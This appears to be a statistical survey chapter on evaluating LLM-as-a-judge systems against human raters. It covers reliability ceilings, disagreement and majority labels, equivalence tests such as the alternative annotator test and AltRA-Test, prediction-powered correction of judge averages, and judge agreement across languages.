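The limit of 0.48 calculated earlier for the law students' scores comes from a general rule: a perfect judge's correlation with a panel's average is the square root of that average's reliability. To derive the rule, suppose that each text has a true score, defined as the average that a very large number of similar raters would give it. A small panel's average is this true score plus some error. The panel's reliability is the share of the variance in its averages that comes from the true scores:

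reliability = variance of true scores / variance of panel averages

A perfect judge gives every text its true score, T. If the panel's errors are independent of the true scores, the covariance between T and the panel's average, Y, is simply the variance of T. The correlation is then

r = Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(Y)] = √[Var(T) / Var(Y)] = √reliability

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives this ceiling for ratings in which some items have more raters, or more disagreement, than others. He recommends using it only with at least 50 items and three ratings per item.

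For coherence in SummEval, Narayanan estimates the reliability of one expert's scores at 0.559. The average of three experts' scores then has a reliability of (3 × 0.559) / (1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.79, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average is √0.79 = 0.89. The judge's correlation of 0.57 is about 64% of that. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the limit in its own way and shows that errors shrink as the number of raters grows. With ten equally reliable experts, the ceiling would be 0.96.

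Cumlin tested the formula on speech, music and film ratings. If the formula is right, the square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate groups of similar raters, so he split the raters of each collection in half and compared the halves. For one set of speech clips, the predicted and measured correlations were both 0.80. For a much noisier set, the formula predicted 0.26 and the measured correlation was 0.30.

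The ceiling, the highest correlation a judge could reach given the noise in the human ratings, helps show whether a low correlation comes from the judge or from the ratings. Cumlin examined an automatic judge of speech quality whose correlation with listeners was 0.87 overall but only 0.39 for clips with sudden bursts of distortion. The ceiling was 0.95 overall and 0.70 for those clips. Noisier human ratings explain some of the drop, but the judge was also much further below the ceiling on those clips.

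Reaching the ceiling is harder than matching a typical person. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both standards. The ceiling is the square root of the panel's reliability, and the standard for a typical person is the correlation between one rater and the average of the others. On relevance in SummEval, Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.594 with the average of the three experts, almost the same as a single expert's 0.595 with the average of the other two, but well below the ceiling of 0.845 for a perfect judge. The comparison with a single expert slightly favours the judge, because an average of three experts is less noisy than an average of two.

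JUDGE-BENCH's upper bounds are too high because each rater is compared with an average that includes the rater's own score. MT-Bench's majority votes probably had the same problem. If three people scored texts at random, each person's scores would still have a correlation of about 1/√3 = 0.58 with the average of all three, although no judge could predict that average. The upper bound for graded ratings of Topical-Chat replies is 0.56, about what random scores would give, and the raters' alpha there was only 0.08. If that alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the highest correlation a judge could reach with the average is about 0.45, so GPT-4o's 0.26 on this dataset is less poor than it looks.

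### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. SummEval's experts saw each other's scores before revising their own, so they may share some errors. The estimate of their reliability would then be too high, and so would the ceiling.

Raters can also agree closely while measuring the wrong quality. Five teachers who graded essays by handwriting could agree almost perfectly without assessing the arguments. SummEval's crowdworkers have a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83 and a ceiling of about 0.91, higher than the experts' ceiling for coherence. A researcher who had only the crowd's ratings would see no reason in these figures to doubt them, and would probably blame the judge for its correlation of 0.03.

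Narayanan suggests checking whether the human scores differ between the systems the benchmark is supposed to rank. The experts' ratings pass this check, but the crowd's ratings fail it. Passing doesn't prove that the ratings are good, since raters who all preferred longer summaries would also score the systems differently.

### When a majority label hides a split

Studies that sort text into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic" usually replace the several human labels on each item with the majority label, so a 3-to-2 vote counts the same as a unanimous one.

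Suppose five people label 100 comments. They are unanimous on 50 and split 3 to 2 on the other 50. Judge A and Judge B each disagree with the majority on ten comments, A only on split comments and B only on unanimous ones.

| | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with a random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 78% |
| Judge B | 90% | 70% |
| Always choosing the majority's label | 100% | 80% |
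| Another human among the five | – | 70% |

The last figure is 70% because two people always agree on the unanimous comments, but only four of the ten possible pairs agree on a 3-to-2 split. Judge B therefore agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, even though it gets ten of the unanimous comments wrong. On the split comments alone, a coin toss would match a randomly chosen rater 50% of the time, while two raters would match each other 40% of the time.

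In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real data by separating items people agreed on from items they didn't. One of their datasets, MNLI, has five human labels per item for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement among the humans, then between the humans' majority label and the most common answer from the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, over repeated runs.

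| MNLI items | Share of items | Alpha among humans | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge gave a different answer on about 11% of the items where all five people agreed, although it appears to have reached human level over all items. It surpassed the humans' agreement only on items where they disagreed with each other. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it differed from the human label about 20% of the time when that label was unanimous.

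The alpha of 1.00 overstates the humans' advantage because Elangovan and colleagues selected those items for the five people's agreement. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The judge's 11% is more informative, but a fair comparison would be with a new human rater.

They found a similar pattern for coherence in SummEval. On the 21% of summaries where the experts were least certain, the judge Mistral Large 2 had an alpha of 0.55 with their median score, while the experts had an alpha of 0.19 with each other. Where the experts were unanimous, the judge's alpha fell to 0.35. Its Spearman's rho, however, was higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62) than on the least certain ones (0.57). The judge apparently ranked the unanimous summaries somewhat better but did not give them the same scores as the experts. For instance, it hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for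 over 24% of the summaries.

Their results for MT-Bench are harder to interpret because the groups are small. In one comparison between Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 matched the human verdict on only 8 of the 14 items on which people were unanimous. In another, between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, it matched 85% of 26 unanimous verdicts but had an alpha of −0.05, because people nearly always preferred GPT-3.5. Splitting the data is useful, but each subset needs enough items and enough examples of each label.

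### When one person would accept two answers

Two raters can give different labels without really disagreeing. Each may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable for a sarcastic comment and pick one because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choice, where a rater must select one label, with a "response set", where the rater selects every label that could reasonably apply.

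Making raters choose a single label loses information that adding more raters can't restore. Suppose ten people judge a comment and five choose "toxic". Five may be sure it is toxic and the other five sure it isn't, or all ten may think both labels are reasonable and have picked one at random. A moderator who removes anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would remove the comment in the second case but not in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit, for example by choosing a clearly defined "maybe".

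This affects the choice of judge because models also differ in how they resolve such cases. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by agreement with forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions to allow or remove comments matched human decisions 30% less closely than Mistral's did. In the published version of the study, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, the judge selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one selected by response sets.

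That is the largest loss they found, and on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. The human response sets were also partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers varied the probability that a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They took the range of probabilities from the models, which answered in both formats. The experiments show that the choice of format could lead researchers to pick the wrong judge, but they don't show how often this happens with real people.

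Their preferred remedy is to write instructions that cover borderline cases. Where this isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets, although these may take raters more effort. For existing data, they found that about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the problem.

### Noise or real difference

Some researchers treat disagreement between raters as noise that arises when people get tired, misread a sentence or apply the scale carelessly. If they are right, averaging more ratings brings the result closer to the right answer. Fabbri and colleagues partly took this view when they asked experts to recheck scores that were far apart. The ceiling formula also treats each rater's difference from the average as error.

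On the other view, often called perspectivism, some disagreement reflects real differences between people, and evaluation should preserve it. Two people may read a joke carefully and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Narayanan mentions an earlier analysis of DICES in which demographic groups flagged much the same replies but had different thresholds for calling them unsafe. Averaging these groups would give a threshold that may suit none of them.

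Elangovan and colleagues accept both interpretations and argue that the right one depends on the task. Whether one sentence follows from another should have a fairly stable answer, while readability depends more on the reader. Disagreement over which of two chatbots answered better can also be evidence that their answers are about equally good. Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the spread of the judge's ratings with the spread of human ratings, within groups of items that have the same human median or majority label. This doesn't penalise people for disagreeing, but it can hide large errors on single items, so they recommend separately checking the items on which all the human raters agree.

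Vote counts alone can't show whether people disagree because of random error or considered opinion. Asking the same people again would help, because considered opinions are more likely to stay the same. According to Narayanan, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of rated chatbot answers, publish only the three most similar ratings out of up to five. This selection makes the ratings look more reliable and may remove minority opinions.

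If disagreement between people is noise, agreeing with them as often as they agree with each other is a low standard. A judge should instead come close to the highest agreement that the noise allows, and rarely contradict people who are unanimous. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This would then show that GPT-4 was at least as useful as one more graduate student rater, but not that it was usually right.

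If people disagree because their preferences differ, a single verdict can't represent everyone. If 60% of people prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's style agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is above the human figure, even though it never agrees with the minority. Anyone claiming human-level agreement would then have to name the group whose preferences the judge matches and report how well it matches people outside the majority.

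## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the human raters' majority label 38% of the time on one dataset and 68% on another, MT-Bench. Their statistical test accepted it as a replacement for a human rater only on the first. Raters there chose among 16 possible relations between two words, and two raters agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, two experts agreed 66% of the time, so GPT-4o needed higher agreement with them to pass.

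An agreement figure alone is not enough to show whether an LLM judge can replace a human rater. The researcher also needs to know how well a human rater would have done on the same items and how much both results could vary from sample to sample. Someone must also decide how much worse than a human rater the judge can be and still be acceptable, given that it costs far less.

### The alternative annotator test

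Calderon and colleagues combine these considerations in a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an LLM can replace a human rater. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave one rater out.
2. On each item, measure how close the judge and the left-out rater each are to the remaining raters. For categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For scores, it depends on the root-mean-square distance from their scores.
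3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters.

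Suppose the left-out rater gives a summary a 2, the other two raters give it a 4 and a 5, and the judge gives it a 4. The judge's root-mean-square distance from the other two raters is √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71, and the left-out rater's is √((2² + 3²)/2) = 2.55, so the judge is closer to them on this item.

A judge does best on this test by always giving the majority label or, for scores, the raters' average. The test therefore favors judges that are typical of the group and can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes.

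### A worked example with one rater

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater on 80, and the rater is at least as close as the judge on 75. Ties count toward both totals, which add up to 155, so 55 items are ties. The judge is strictly closer on 25 items and the rater on 20.

Each item gets a value of 1 if the rater is closer, −1 if the judge is closer and 0 for a tie. The average, d̄, is (20 − 25)/100 = −0.05, and the standard deviation, s, is 0.67. With a margin of 0.1, the test statistic is

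t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n) = (−0.05 − 0.1) / 0.067 = −2.23

The one-sided p-value is 0.014, below the usual limit of 0.05, so the judge wins against this rater before the correction for multiple tests. Without the margin, t is −0.74 and the p-value is 0.23, so the judge doesn't win. A lead of five items in a hundred could easily be luck, and the same percentage lead would need nearly 500 items to reach statistical significance.

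The correction makes it harder for the judge to beat a rater. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. For three raters, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge beats the rater with the largest p-value that is within its limit, and every rater with a smaller p-value. If the other two p-values are 0.004 and 0.30, the judge beats two of the three raters and passes. If they are 0.03 and 0.30, it beats none, even though two of its three p-values are below 0.05.

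### What the margin decides

The margin is the lead that a human rater may have over the judge. A margin of 0.1 allows the rater to be strictly closer to the group on up to ten more items per hundred than the judge. If the numbers in the example were reversed, with the rater closer on 25 items and the judge on 20, a margin of 0.2 would again give a t of −2.23. The judge can therefore win even when the expert was closer to the other experts on more items.

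Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In their tests, nearly every judge passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05. Between those values, a researcher's choice of margin can often determine whether a judge passes.

The test is still useful, because anyone who replaces a person with a cheaper judge accepts some loss of quality and has to state how much by setting the margin. But the recommended values allow the largest loss in expert work, where a wrong verdict may do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the researcher can justify, for example by the consequences of mistakes. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results. Reporting the smallest margin at which the judge wins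 (about 0.06 in the example, before correction) would also let readers apply their own standard.

The basic test also doesn't correct for chance agreement. On SummEval, the small model Mistral-7B ranked best of six judges on the test's own measure, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when the labels are this uneven, and testing each quality separately. When they tested the qualities separately, most judges passed on coherence and relevance and failed on consistency and fluency.

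On nine of the ten datasets, at least one judge passed with at least one kind of prompt. No judge passed on MT-Bench, although the original study had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Both results can be true, because a judge fails unless the data show that it is good enough. Even a good judge can fail when the humans disagree a lot or the sample is small. The MT-Bench data had only about two ratings per item, so there was usually only one remaining rater to compare the judge with.

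### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs many ratings from each rater, but in many datasets each person rates only a few items. In a collection of persuasive arguments, for example, no rater labelled more than two of the tested items. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require knowing who gave which rating. Their team includes all three people who developed the earlier test.

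AltRA-Test draws three human ratings for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and calculates alpha again. It repeats this 300 times on resampled items. The judge passes if the fall in alpha stays within a margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The margin is 10% of the human panel's disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

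On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60, so the mixed panel's alpha could fall by up to 0.04, to 0.56, and still pass. With a step-by-step prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65 and passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered it to 0.58, within the margin on average, but failed because too many resamples fell outside the margin. GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, so it would have failed even if the test had ignored variation across resamples.

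The margin is a little more generous than it sounds, because only two of the three pairs in a panel of three include the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, a 10% rise in the panel's disagreement means that the judge disagrees with people 15% more than people disagree with each other.

The margin also grows as human agreement falls, so even a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is very low. In simulations, a random judge passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the humans' alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

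Simulations can also show whether the test accepts the right judges, because the researchers know the true labels. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of judges that made fewer errors than the humans and about 1% of those that made more. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. One real dataset, of small photographs, also has known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But naming the object in a photograph is much more clear-cut than judging an essay. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the humans.

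### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model accepts every kind of input, so this made 201 pairs of a judge and a dataset. With the default step-by-step prompt, the judge passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. The earlier study's nine out of ten counts datasets on which any judge passed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If one judge passes on a dataset and ten fail, the earlier study's method counts one success out of one dataset, while counting pairs gives one success out of eleven. Both studies publish enough detail to compare them on either basis.

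| What is counted | Alternative annotator test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets where at least one judge passed with some prompt | 9 of 10 | at least 16 of 20 |
| Judge–dataset pairs, one standard prompt | 25 of 56 (45%) | 71 of 201 (35%) |
| Judge–dataset pairs, each judge's best prompt | – | 95 of 201 (47%) |

When compared on the same basis, the two studies' results are fairly close, although they used different models, datasets and margins. Pass rates depend heavily on the judge. With its best prompt for each dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while the small model Llama-3.2-3B passed on 2 of 12. The overall pass rate is lower because 11 of the 18 models were open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

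The rise from 71 to 95 is partly luck, because a judge was tested with up to five prompts on the same items and needed to pass with only one. The best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 83 pairs.

Omar and colleagues ran both tests on seven of their 12 text datasets, mostly well-known English collections. With their best prompts, judges passed AltRA-Test in 37 of 77 judge-dataset pairs, or 48%. All 11 judges passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how lonely the writer of a text was, where the human raters agreed so closely (alpha of 0.90) that a judge had almost no room for error. The overall figures also include five non-text datasets with a human alpha below the recommended 0.2. All seven judges passed on one of these, about the quality of synthetic speech, but this means little because the human alpha was only 0.05.

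The two tests often disagree about the same judge. With a margin of 0.1, the older alternative annotator test accepted 35 of the 77 text pairs, nearly as many as AltRA-Test, but the tests gave the same result on only 53 (69% agreement, Cohen's kappa 0.37). On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test accepted nine judges and the older test accepted none. On SummEval, the older test accepted the small model Qwen3-8B as a replacement for any of the three experts, while AltRA-Test rejected it. One possible reason is that alpha, unlike the older test, corrects for chance, but without known labels nobody can tell which test was right.

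Whether a judge passes also depends on whom the panel represents. On DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot replies, four judges passed when the test used ratings from all 123 raters. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters. Both failures were narrow and could be due to chance, since each judge took 13 tests. They are a reason to collect more ratings from that group, but they don't yet prove a bias against it.

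### The Statistical Turing Test

Both of these tests accept a judge that agrees with people better than they agree with each other. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead require the judge to be indistinguishable from a human rater. Their Statistical Turing Test replaces each person in a group with the judge in turn and checks that alpha neither rises nor falls by more than a margin. They base the margin on the difference in alpha between two groups of people who rated the same items.

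GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with and without the model. It failed on judging whether politicians' statements were true, although alpha was 0.098 for the human group and 0.100 with the model included. The failure means that the data couldn't establish equivalence, not that they showed a difference. He et al. attribute it to the difficulty of fact-checking and to the model's habit of choosing the middle category over "true" or "false". The model does have that habit, but it can't have lowered the average agreement, which didn't fall.

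The test had little chance of detecting a bad judge on the politicians' statements. The group had 43 people, so replacing one of them hardly affected alpha. Even random labels lowered it by only 0.008, well within the average margin of 0.034. The formula also appears to treat resamples of the data as independent observations. If so, a researcher could lower the p-value by drawing more resamples, without collecting any new ratings.

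### Correcting the judge's average

Often the goal is an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable. In that case the judge doesn't have to replace anyone. It can rate every answer while people rate a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to correct the judge's average. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. In its simplest form,

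corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the sample

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers, and people rate a random 200 of them.

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 140 | 22 | 162 |
| Judge rejects | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 146 | 54 | 200 |

In the sample, people accept 73% and the judge accepts 81%, which is eight points too high. The corrected average is 80% − 8% = 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.1 points. The 200 human ratings alone would give 73% ± 6.2 points. Getting the narrower interval without the judge would take about 288 human ratings, so using the judge saves about 88.

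The uncorrected estimate of 80% would have been wrong despite a margin of error of less than one point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the direction of this bias depends on how many of the answers are good. The judge in the example accepts 96% of good answers and rejects 59% of bad ones, so it overestimates the share of good answers when the true share is below 91% and underestimates it when the true share is higher. A chatbot with 50% good answers would score 68% and one with 95% would score 93%, which shrinks the real gap of 45 points to 25.

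The same paper corrects the average using these two error rates:

corrected average = (judge's average + share of bad answers rejected − 1) / (share of good answers accepted + share of bad answers rejected − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.80 + 0.59 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.59 − 1) = 71%, close to the 72% from the other method. A weaker judge requires more human ratings, because as the two shares approach 50%, the denominator approaches zero and small errors in estimating the shares cause large errors in the result.

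Error rates can also differ between types of answer, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that allows the judge to be more reliable on some outputs than on others. If a judge favours one chatbot's style, its error rates will differ for that chatbot. Human ratings of another chatbot's answers then can't safely be used to correct that chatbot's score, and each chatbot in a comparison may need its own human-rated sample.

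### How many human ratings a correction saves

The reduction in the number of human ratings needed depends on r, the correlation between the judge's and the humans' ratings of single items. If judge ratings are practically unlimited and the researcher weights them optimally in the correction, each human rating adds as much precision as 1/(1 − r²) human ratings would without the judge.

| Correlation with human ratings | 100 human ratings do the work of |
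|---|---|
| 0.4 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

In the example, r is 0.62, so the best weighting would make 100 ratings worth about 164, compared with 144 for the simple version. Narayanan's judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts on SummEval, which would make 100 expert ratings worth about 123 to 159. This formula can't use a correlation between the average scores of whole systems, however high.

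Dorner (2024) proves in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% correct. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers in every 100 and also 10 of the 90 correct ones. Half its rejections are then mistakes, which only human labels can reveal. The correlation between verdict and truth is 0.67, which makes 100 human labels as useful as 180 would be without the judge. If the judge made some of its errors by accepting wrong answers, the gain would be smaller.

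This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. A judge clearly stronger than the model it evaluates can save more than half, but Dorner found that the savings in practice were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

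## Agreement with human raters in other languages

In German, GPT-4 agreed with human raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other. It came near that level in English but fell well short of it in Japanese. These results come from *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies to compare an LLM judge with people outside English. The study gathered over 20,000 human judgments in English and eight other languages, on texts from a writing tool that also ran on GPT-4. Three paid raters scored each text on five qualities, including linguistic acceptability (whether it sounds right to a native speaker) and task quality (whether it does what the prompt asked).

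The researchers measured agreement with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of items given that label by the judge that humans labeled the same way with the share of items given it by humans that the judge also labeled that way. The weighted score averages these results, giving common labels more weight. Like percent agreement, it doesn't correct for chance.

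| Language | Humans with each other | GPT-4 and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| English | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Chinese | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Czech | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 gave most texts the top score, even when the raters gave lower scores or disagreed with each other. Hada and colleagues found this upward bias most evident in Chinese and Japanese, which don't use the Latin script, and in Czech, which has fewer resources than most of the other languages.

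But most of the texts were good, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated agreement, and this may also have exaggerated the differences between languages. If 95% of English texts and 80% of Japanese texts deserve full marks, a judge that gives everything full marks will be right 95% of the time in English and 80% in Japanese. The English raters' agreement of 0.98 suggests that they gave nearly every text the same scores, so GPT-4 had few chances to be too generous. Part of the gap could therefore be due to GPT-4 writing worse Japanese than English, rather than judging Japanese less accurately.

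### Good and bad summaries in ten languages

For *METAL*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to write some summaries well and others badly, to get a wider range of quality. They collected 100 summaries in each of ten languages, and three trained native speakers rated each one. The table shows GPT-4's F1 scores as a judge when it was given detailed instructions.

| Language | Acceptability: humans | Acceptability: GPT-4 | Task quality: humans | Task quality: GPT-4 |
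|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| French | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Turkish | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

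The human columns help show whether low agreement comes from a weak judge or from divided raters. Japanese raters almost always agreed on whether a summary sounded natural, so disagreement among them can't explain why GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.47. The same is true of Bengali, where GPT-4's agreement was 0.22, even lower than the 0.44 of the weaker GPT-3.5. This suggests that GPT-4 applied a consistently different standard rather than just making random mistakes.

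Agreement was not generally higher in English. On task quality, GPT-4 agreed with people less in English than in any other language. In Swahili, which has far fewer resources than Japanese, GPT-4 nearly matched human agreement on acceptability, and Google's PaLM 2 exceeded it at 0.88. GPT-4 also detected hallucinations (made-up content) well, with an F1 of at least 0.85 in every language except Bengali, where it scored 0.72.

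With 100 summaries per language, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours GPT-4, because its F1 is measured against the majority vote and the humans' F1 is measured against single raters.

### Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, without translating any from another. Half were about health or finance and half about local culture, such as why film actors rarely become prominent in Karnataka's politics, though they do in neighbouring states.

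Between 12 and 20 models answered in each language. Three native speakers evaluated each answer or pair of answers on a smartphone. They worked for Karya, a data company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities. Most of those who gave feedback had never worked with a language model's answers before.

| Format and questions | Kappa among humans | Kappa between GPT-4 and humans |
|---|---|---|
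| Pairwise, all | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct scoring, all | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Direct scoring, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct scoring, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The pairwise result of 0.49 equals GPT-4's rescaled agreement on the English answers in MT-Bench, with ties included. The comparisons in Indian languages may have been easier, though, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to small models with little training in those languages. In Hindi and Kannada, GPT-4 agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Its pairwise agreement was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

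With direct scoring, agreement dropped most in Bengali and Odia, although human raters agreed with each other about equally well in all ten languages. GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did and missed grammatical mistakes and false statements. In pairwise comparisons where people had found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the raters.

Factors other than language may explain some of the gap in direct scoring. The raters searched the web to check facts, which GPT-4 apparently couldn't do. Under their guidelines, any incorrect statement was also a hallucination, while GPT-4 was told to judge whether the answer was consistent with the "input content", which here was only a question.

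Agreement on the ranking of whole models also varied by language. Kendall's tau between GPT-4's ranking and the human one averaged 0.76 for pairwise comparison and 0.65 for direct scoring. With direct scoring, it was 0.91 in Telugu but only 0.43 in Bengali, where GPT-4 and the human raters put about 30 of the 105 pairs of models in opposite orders.

*Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) also found Bengali difficult. In each of four languages, three native speakers with formal training in the language scored about 100 answers. The researchers compared the average scores with those of several judges, including Hercule, an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for grading. The last row below is an estimate of the human ceiling that treats the published agreement between raters as the reliability of one rater's scores.

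| Pearson's r with the human average | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Hercule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among raters | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Human raters agreed with each other equally well in Bengali and Hindi, yet GPT-4o reached 76% of the ceiling in Hindi and only 46% in Bengali. Its two correlations differ by a little over two standard errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Hercule reached 92% of the ceiling in Urdu. The study has no English ratings for comparison.

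### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons cover more tasks. A benchmark by Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2025) includes answers that models write from retrieved documents. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), covers the widest range of tasks and languages. People rated answers to open-ended questions in ten languages and summaries of customer reviews in twelve, on scales from 1 to 7. LLM judges received the same instructions as the raters.

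The table shows how often the judges put two systems in the same order as people did, and how often they correctly ordered or tied two individual texts. All figures are averages over languages or, for translation, over language pairs.

| Judge | Answers: systems | Answers: single texts | Summaries: systems | Summaries: single texts | Translation: systems | Translation: single texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
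| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

GPT-4.1 ranked systems almost as people did, but its judgments of single answers were much less reliable. It scored 0.57 on single answers, only 12 points above Mistral 7B, which ranked systems little better than chance. LLM judges are also less reliable on single texts than on whole systems in English, so the gap isn't a sign of weakness in other languages.

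GPT-4.1 also scored leniently, as GPT-4 had, and gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from four to nine of the systems. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that LLM judges may rank summarisation systems correctly by relying on features of the text other than the qualities they are supposed to assess.

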